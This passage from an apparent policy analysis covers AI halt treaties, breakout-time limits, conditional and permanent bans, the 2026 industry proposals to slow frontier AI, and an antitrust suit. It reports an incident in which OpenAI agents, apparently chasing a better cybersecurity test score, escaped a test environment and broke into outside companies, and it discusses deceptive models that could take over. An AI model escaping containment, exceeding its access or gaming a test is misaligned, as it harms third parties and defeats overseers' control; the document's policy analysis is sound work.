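They expect this could take decades. Countries would give up their chips under a treaty that has no end date and doesn't set the conditions for lifting the halt. The council must agree on any amendment, so either China or the United States could keep the halt in force after the other was satisfied that it could end. A member may leave with twelve months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it can still face protective actions afterwards.

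### Where verification is weakest

Satellites can pick out data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s by their electrical substations and waste heat. Inspectors might also have to visit aluminium smelters, which use comparable power, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. Smaller clusters are harder to find but take longer to do anything forbidden.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering such clusters |
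|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Authorities would register clusters of each size shortly before they could complete a banned run, which leaves very little time for delays. The schedule also conflicts with Article V, which allows 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. Under the commentary's timeline, registering the smallest ones would take until the second year.

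Some chips are already unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If 1% of the lower figure, or 1,000 chips, stayed hidden in one place, they could reach the treaty's ceiling in 12 days. However, the ceiling is deliberately far below the level Scher and colleagues consider dangerous. The same chips would need more than three years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling.

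Without research limits, better algorithms would shorten that time. Even if they cut the compute needed by only a factor of three each year, as the commentary assumes, after three years the hidden cluster could do in about six weeks what would have taken it three years at the start. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one (16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6). The rules would then cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all of these, and they think no one should.

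Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold on its own. The limits on compute therefore depend on the research ban, although the ban is the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to check.

Chips could eventually contain tamper-resistant parts that report what the chips are doing, so that inspectors would not have to be on site. Scher and colleagues expect these parts to take two to five years to develop, and owners would then have to replace or refit their existing chips. The treaty's annexes would have to close some gaps in the rules. Article IV, for example, limits each training run but doesn't state whether ten small runs on the same model count as one large one.

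### Setting the limit by breakout time

Another approach starts from breakout time, which is how long a cheat would need to build what the agreement bans. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The 1946 consultants had expected about the same margin from their plan.

A proposal from September 2026 applies this to AI. Negotiators would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one, meaning one capable of fully autonomous recursive self-improvement or of helping someone carry out a biological weapons attack. They would then set the limit low enough to give other countries time to notice a violation and stop it.

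In an example with invented numbers, the dangerous level is 100. Because better models help build their successors, each step is faster than the last. Going from 40 to 60 takes 18 months, from 60 to 80 takes 12, and from 80 to 100 takes 6. Other countries need nine months to discover a secret project and three more to stop it.

| Best permitted model | Breakout time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 months | The cheat finishes 6 months before anyone can stop it |
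| 60 | 18 months | Other countries stop it with 6 months to spare |
| 40 | 36 months | Other countries stop it with 24 months to spare |

Permitting a model at 80 would be a mistake, even though the model itself may be harmless. Negotiators could lower the limit or the number of chips that anyone may hold. If halving the chips doubled the time, a limit of 80 would give 12 months, which is only just enough. The 2026 proposal aims for an estimated two to three years, so that even if the true figure were only a third of a three-year estimate, there would still be a year to act.

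The authority would also lower the permitted level of capability or number of chips if someone published a more efficient algorithm or released a more powerful open model. The proposal suggests starting with the deletion of GPT-6 and some of Anthropic's best models. Deleting them would gain less time than it seems, because by the proposal's estimate open models are only six to eight months behind, and nobody can recall them.

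Breakout time is a better basis for a limit than the harmlessness of today's models, but it is harder to estimate for AI than for a bomb. Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but there is no comparable way to measure how far a model is from being dangerous. Unlike enriched uranium, which does not help anyone enrich more, a good model can also speed up work on a better one.

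The draft treaty accepts a fairly short breakout time in exchange for letting people keep using AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. But the world would then lose most of its current uses of AI.

### Waiting for a trigger

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in 2024, would let development continue for now. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would decide when AI had reached that point. They have experience with this testing and are independent of AI companies.

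Specialised systems, such as those for climate modelling or drug discovery, would be exempt. A developer could also keep training more general models after the trigger if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below about 0.002% (one in 50,000) a year. The proposal takes this standard from nuclear reactors. The limit applies to each model, so 20 models that just met it would together carry a risk of about 0.04% a year.

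Probably no one could demonstrate so small a risk. Reactor engineers can draw on failure rates for pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on AI systems that try to escape control. METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods could distinguish a "low" risk from a higher one, let alone measure thousandths of a per cent.

Critics of the conditional treaty also object that it lets countries keep racing until danger is close and hope to stop then, when the dangerous model might be nearly finished. The safety institutes could also disagree. They are independent of the companies but not of their governments, and an American institute might hesitate to declare an emergency just as an American company was pulling ahead.

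In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch and Halt" scenario, in which governments first build the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict AI, then impose a worldwide halt if there is political will for it. A government that doubts AI will escape control could still support the first stage, because the same monitoring would help prevent misuse, including by terrorists.

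They compare this with three alternatives and rate the risks of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

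The ratings are the judgements of researchers who already favoured a halt. The low risks in the first row also depend on the halt happening. If an off switch existed but nobody dared to use it, the danger of losing control would be much the same as without one. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the scenario is hard to bring about and is not a complete strategy, since people would still have to work out how to resume development safely.

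The conditional treaty has a trigger but includes little detail on how members would check on each other, a gap the off switch fills. Governments could build the monitoring system now and let the safety institutes advise on when to use it. They would have to start well before the trigger, because finding and registering the world's chips could take years.

### The case for a permanent ban

Some philosophers think even a long conditional halt may not be enough. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that humanity may need a permanent ban on advanced AI research to survive. Sterri and Skjelbred distrust the usual alternative of making AI safer as it develops. They argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that safety work, by preventing small accidents, may remove the warnings that would persuade the public to support a ban. They add that some safety methods also make AI more useful to customers,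 and so help to pay for more powerful systems.

The case for a permanent ban is strongest if the danger recurs every year. A 1% yearly chance of catastrophe adds up to about 63% over a century, while the reactor standard of 0.002% a year adds up to about 0.2%. A temporary halt is therefore enough only if researchers use it to make the yearly risk very small and developers then keep it that small. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has good reason to want a permanent ban.

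By the same arithmetic, a ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year will probably not last the century either. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a ban on using AI, but not on researching it, could end with the sudden release of powerful systems that nobody had tested gradually in the real world.

Winning support for a ban is also a problem. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that activists should let accidents happen and use them to argue for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of an uncertain benefit. They also doubt that the strategy would work. A company could dismiss a small accident as a fault it had fixed, a very large one might come too late, and a deceptive system might behave well until it was powerful enough to take over.

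Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on anger about unemployment. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, trade unions, which have far more members than AI safety organisations, might demand an international ban. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that supporters of this plan might have to let automation speed up, and oppose measures that soften its effects, so that workers suffer enough to act. They call this ethically dubious and admit that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power or leave skilled people angry enough to misuse AI. Workers would probably not trust allies who had helped to put them out of work.

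The main objection to a permanent ban is that it would give up the benefits of advanced AI even if researchers later learned to make it safe. Sterri and Skjelbred, who count temporary moratoria as bans, largely agree and write that reliable alignment or control would be much more desirable than a blanket ban. Bostrom and colleagues also held that safe superintelligence should very probably arrive eventually.

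How much people would lose under a permanent ban depends on what more limited AI can do. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who supported the 2025 statement, called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and argued that controllable tools could help people far more reliably. The loss may be modest if such tools can cure most diseases, but if some cures need a more general intelligence, people will keep dying of those diseases for as long as the ban lasts.

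Defenders of a permanent ban can reply that extinction would also deprive later generations of those cures, and of any chance to change the rule. This is a strong argument for a ban while the risk is high, but not for keeping it once researchers have shown that the risk is negligible. A conditional ban can address the same concern by setting a very demanding condition for lifting it, as long as the countries enforcing the ban are willing to recognise when someone has met that condition.

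## The 2026 proposal by AI companies to slow down

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of the four biggest AI companies publicly agreed that AI development should go more slowly. Under their plan, which was much weaker than a ban, the companies would keep training better models but take more time over safety. Most of the plan depended on competitors doing the same. By December, Anthropic had postponed a training run and restricted how it would use its newest models, but outside evaluators had found that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

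### Why no company slows down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' problem in July 2026. They might all be safer if they slowed down together, but any company that slowed alone would risk losing to the others. The earlier example of two companies deciding whether to run safety tests also fits a slowdown, with the same numbers. The prize is worth 100, and the risk of catastrophe is 1% if both companies slow down, 10% if only one races and 20% if both race.

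That example counted a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race, which is unlikely to be how people who say they fear one see it. The table shows one company's expected payoff under that assumption and when it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 400. In the last column, the company also thinks its rival is careless and that leaving the rival to race alone would raise the risk of catastrophe to 25%.

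| | Catastrophe no worse than losing | Catastrophe costs 400 | Catastrophe costs 400, rival careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 49.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| Only this company races | 81 | 41 | 41 |
| Only this company slows down | 9 | −31 | −92.5 |
| Both race | 40 | −40 | −40 |

As before, the company does better by racing if a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race. If it values a catastrophe at −400, it does better by slowing down whether or not its rival does. But if it also considers its rival careless, it wants to slow down only when the rival does. This resembles Anthropic's argument in February 2026, when it withdrew its general promise to pause.

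The kind of agreement needed depends on which of these descriptions is right. If two companies distrust each other but both fear a catastrophe, they have no reason to cheat, and each mainly needs proof that the other is slowing down. Companies that care only about winning would cheat if they could, so someone would also have to punish cheating.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models caution as a matter of degree. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus *s* wins the race, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

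If all the teams know one another's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. The runner-up gains by overtaking if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value it expects from letting the leader win. This is true whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't set its safety level above Δ/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader accepts an 80% risk of disaster.

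If the teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level. When abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that level is 1/(*ne*) for *n* teams, or 1 if the formula gives more. The formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Abilities unknown | Abilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
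| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 61% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk here, but so, more surprisingly, does information about rivals' progress. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its safety work to almost nothing, whereas a team that doesn't know how far along the others are chooses an intermediate level. This is a reason for companies to let outsiders check their safety work without publishing how capable their unreleased models are.

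The model includes no agreements, and no team in it learns anything by waiting. The proposals to slow down are meant to change both.

### Coordinated pausing

A forerunner appeared in 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that all frontier developers should stop certain work whenever one of them found a dangerous ability in a model. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside bodies test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
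2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. The other developers hear of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the models reach certain safety thresholds.

The pause would cover training, new releases and the publication of related research. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use. They cannot restrict access to a model once people have been able to download its weights, so participating companies would have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models.

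Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of pausing. It could be voluntary, with only public pressure behind it. Developers could agree to pause under certain conditions, or they could all hire the same auditor, which would tell the other developers when one developer's model failed its tests. In the strictest version, the law would require both the tests and the pauses.

The scheme's main attraction is that a developer could report a danger honestly without falling behind, because its rivals would have to stop too. But those rivals would lose money because of someone else's model, and would have good reason to argue that their own models were not similar. Alaga and Schuett leave open which models count as similar and how dangerous a model must be to fail. They say only that the threshold for failing should be very high, because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models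 pass. A shared auditor could settle individual cases, but it would need agreed definitions first.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is strong support for the principle, but the group was small and did not have to agree on a threshold. Alaga and Schuett also warned that an agreement between competitors to stop work might break antitrust law.

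### The break-in and the July statement

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to ask for a way to slow down. Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

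On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were apparently trying to score better on a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face contained the break-in by itself, days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own test.

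OpenAI paused some of its training and withdrew the unreleased model involved. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level of risk at which OpenAI's policy promises a pause, but OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July. Coordinated pausing would have required the other companies to stop work on similar models too, but there was no such agreement, so each company decided for itself what the incident meant for its own work.

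*Pacing the Frontier* came out a week later, on 28 July. It had more than 1,200 signatories within a day or so, and later 1,386. Some of them decide what their companies train, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped to shape the wording. The statement was therefore partly a request from the industry's managers, although the signatories' comments are personal.

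The statement's signatories ask only for the means to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" and that they wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's help.

Some signatories wanted to move faster than the statement proposed. In comments published with *Pacing the Frontier*, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wrote that he hoped companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the plan would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse.

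### Amodei's case for pacing

Six weeks later Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues for slowing down now because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. If nobody restrained it, recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

The other reason was the Hugging Face incident. It did little economic damage and hurt nobody, but Amodei argued that more capable agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought the problem extended beyond OpenAI, because similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies,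 including his own.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside experts lasting access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
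- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can check that the other complies.

The first step makes the others possible, because a company that promises to slow down needs some way to prove it. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

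Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside tests just before release come too late. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and a misaligned model could do harm during that time or tamper with its successor. The Hugging Face incident happened during development, so no test of a finished product could have caught it. Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from the idea, but the incident supports its argument.

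Pacing is meant to gain time for safety work by limiting how fast models become more capable. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for alignment work. They would study models that can already deceive people, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. The public would also have more time to decide how it wanted to use AI.

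This is also why Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

The comparison is reasonable for alignment research but not for the rest of the plan. In 2023, companies could have admitted evaluators and governments could have begun work on common standards, without waiting for more dangerous models. Much of what Amodei now asks for is slow institutional work of this kind. His reasoning also leaves only a short period for a slowdown, after models become worth studying and before they become too dangerous to study safely.

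### The replies

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals answered within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed in the right direction but that "the details need working through". None of these short replies committed a company to a particular speed.

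Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed with Amodei within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the regulated companies. This was a fair test, but it was harder to meet for the second and third steps of the plan than for the first, because a company can admit evaluators by itself but needs others to agree on common standards.

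On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets common standards of a sort, but controls and audits do not themselves limit how fast a company improves its models.

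### What the companies did next

Huamani reported in September that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI had also called for mandatory national safety requirements a few days before Amodei's essay. The accord's signatories, including Google, Meta and Musk's company, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working with the company as evaluators. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from METR's reports, as it did in November.

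On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It set out five principles for a law on frontier AI and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. Parekh gives details of both.

| What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use | Risk reports every three to six months |
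| Tests by the government or licensed bodies, which could block training or release | Outside reviews, but the company decides |
| Embedded evaluators | A METR team since October |
| A wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model can help to build better ones | A 14-day wait |
| Capability thresholds that block training or use of a model without matching gains in safety | A delay of at least six weeks to the next model, and a pause in general releases |

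Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers against misuse. It was moving more than 100 technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier.

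These measures put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Lotz quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a pause in releases mainly protects people from misuse by customers. It offers less protection against a dangerous model the company is using internally, which was the problem in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic also calls the measures experiments, so it can end them whenever it chooses.

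Amodei presents the 14-day wait as a first small step towards a speed limit, but it would slow research very little. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last one did. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so in 14 days they do the work that would have taken about 11.7 days with the new one, and lose a little over two days. On the same assumption, they would lose 10 to 15 days during a wait of 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait may be more useful as a quarantine, since it gives safety staff time to find faults in a model before it helps to train its successor.

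The best evidence on whether Anthropic has slowed down is METR's assessment, published on 5 November and summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Over 11 weeks between August and October, a small team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

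The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the tests. It falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. The assessment ended before the measures of late November, so it cannot show whether they work. It suggests that Anthropic was speeding up at about the time its chief executive was calling on everyone to slow down, a contrast that the news agency AP (2026) put in its headline.

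Undoing an acceleration of that size would take much more than a single delay. If a company normally took 26 weeks to produce each generation of models, adding six weeks to every generation would reduce its pace by about 19%. Halving its pace would mean adding 26 weeks to each one.

### What the sceptics say

The September essay referred to "a balanced rate" without specifying how slow that was. An evaluator cannot check this the way they can check whether a company has used a new model within 14 days of training it. Berkowitz doubted from the start that the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

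The numbers in the second essay did not satisfy critics either. Häggström had earlier compared pacing to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that 85 would have been a better figure instead of 50. He calculated that if only six more generations of models remained before people lost control, six waits of 14 days would delay that loss by at most 84 days. This assumes that research stops completely during each wait, so the real delay would be shorter.

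Häggström wants companies to stop and warn the public, whatever their rivals do. Amodei answers that stopping would let authoritarian states build AI first and would give up great benefits. He also believes people can build AI safely, and writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This is a trigger condition of a kind, but the essay does not say what evidence would change the company's mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but argues that a company that leads by example on safety while racing to superintelligence draws others into competing on both.

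Developers outside the agreement limit what it can achieve. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, and quoted Amodei's warning that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. According to Parekh, the second essay gives this lead as rarely more than six to twelve months. The hope in the first essay was to gain a year or two. Even if every American company took part and used up the whole lead, they would gain a year at most. Amodei wants to preserve the lead with tighter controls on chip exports, and welcomes the first steps in talks between Washington and Beijing. Without an agreement that includes China, the plan probably cannot gain as much time as intended.

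Critics also point to who proposed the slowdown and when. Anthropic was leading the race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Karpf points out. Congressional elections were less than two months away, and politicians were looking for ways to restrict AI. A mild slowdown designed by the industry might have prevented a harsher one, such as the forced pause and ban on the most advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for.

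Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares, which began trading in November, rose by about 8% early on the day of the second essay. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to harm the company much. They may have thought that safer models would sell better, or that a slower race would benefit the leading company. Amodei could fairly reply that a leader that delays alone, as Anthropic did, gives up part of its advantage. The suspicion of self-interest applies more to the common limits he wants for the whole industry, which would also hold back the companies trying to catch up.

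## The antitrust suit and whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for agreeing to slow down. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, tests whether rival companies may lawfully restrain AI together. Even a lawful slowdown could keep today's leaders ahead, depending on what the companies or the government limit.

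### The case

The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They filed the suit on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for one of these services.

The plaintiffs rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements in restraint of trade. They allege a horizontal agreement, one between direct competitors, to slow the rate at which the four companies improve their products (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They claim that subscribers get less for their money than they would if the companies competed at full speed (Claims Journal, *Lawsuit*, 2026). They want a court order against the agreement and treble damages,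 three times the loss.

If ten million people paid $20 a month and the slowdown made the service 5% less valuable for a year, each would have lost $12, and the companies would owe $360 million after the damages were trebled. A court order would probably matter more to companies of this size, because it could stop them from coordinating at all.

The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as the acceptance. They also argue that the coordination began to form with the employees' statement in July.

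The executives' statements about antitrust law are also part of the evidence. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the day after that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. To the plaintiffs, this shows that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. But a careful company would also ask for permission. If courts treat such requests as evidence of guilt, executives will have a reason to discuss safety coordination less openly.

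The plaintiffs may have difficulty proving an agreement. Competitors can behave alike without agreeing to, so courts look for a commitment to a common plan. None of the September replies named a speed, a date or a limit. Lehane's remark suggests something more definite, but it did not mention SpaceXAI. The harm is also hard to show, since METR's estimate suggests Anthropic was speeding up at the time. The plaintiffs could answer that progress would have been faster still without the agreement.

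The plaintiffs oppose a "shortcut" in which companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and they accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. Under this position, a company unwilling to slow down alone would have to wait for the government to act, and the government has so far shown little interest in slowing any company.

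The case was still at an early stage at the start of December 2026, with no reported ruling on whether the public statements amount to an agreement.

### How antitrust law treats a joint delay

Taken literally, section 1 would forbid many ordinary contracts, so courts read it as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. They decide what is unreasonable in two main ways.

Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se, which means that a court condemns them without considering their effects or motives. Even a sincere safety justification is therefore no defence. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that a coordinated delay in releasing models could resemble a limit on output.

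The companies could reply that they still sell as much AI as anyone wants to buy and have only slowed its improvement. Courts usually reserve the per se rule for kinds of agreement they know well, and they have seen few agreements about the pace of innovation. In one such case, in 1969, the US Justice Department sued the main American car makers for agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment. The car makers settled, so the court never decided whether the agreement was illegal per se.

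Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiffs must first show that an agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants must then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiffs can still win by pointing to a less restrictive way of getting those benefits. Here the companies could argue that common safety standards make customers more willing to buy AI. It would be harder to defend a slowdown on the grounds that it prevents a catastrophe, because preventing one, however valuable, is not a benefit to competition.

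The Supreme Court took this view in *National Society of Professional Engineers* in 1978. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, since Congress had already chosen competition as the general rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One argues that the 1978 decision may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Another thinks the rule of reason can handle legitimate cooperation.

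Both may be right about different agreements. If several companies adopted the same test for dangerous capabilities, and the test took six weeks to run, they could defend it as a safety standard that customers value. An agreement to release every model six weeks late without any test would be much harder to defend, although subscribers would wait just as long.

Judges have reason to distrust safety arguments from competitors. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They argued that plastic was dangerous in a fire, and the proposal to approve it lost by four votes. A jury later found that the steel makers had broken antitrust law, and in 1988 the Supreme Court rejected their claim to immunity.

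### The legal routes to a slowdown

Congress could exempt some agreements from antitrust law. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to do this, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would let companies share information about certain security risks and agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, and people losing the ability to oversee a system or shut it down. The bill also covers AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these.

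Companies planning a joint delay would first have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, but would not need approval. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was their "exclusive purpose". Other aims could account for only an insubstantial part of what they did. The government could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove this, or if the delay was likely to increase the covered risks overall.

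This is a fairly demanding test of motive, but the bill does little about the effects on competitors. It expressly does not permit price-fixing, market allocation or boycotts, but this limit applies only to information sharing, not to joint delays. A delay sincerely meant to reduce a risk could therefore qualify even if it also kept smaller rivals out. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and no condition for ending it, and the public could not see the companies' notice. The bill also would not cover a slowdown meant to protect jobs or give society time to adapt, which is part of what Amodei wants.

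In its announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks's office presented the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and did not mention joint delays. Google was among the supporters.

The bill borrows from a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. That law is a weaker precedent for joint delays, because warning a competitor about hackers does not make either company's product worse. Its protections also expire unless Congress renews them. In November, banks, utilities and other industries were asking for an extension to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*). An expiry date would be useful in the AI bill too, because Congress would have to look at how companies had used the exemption before extending it.

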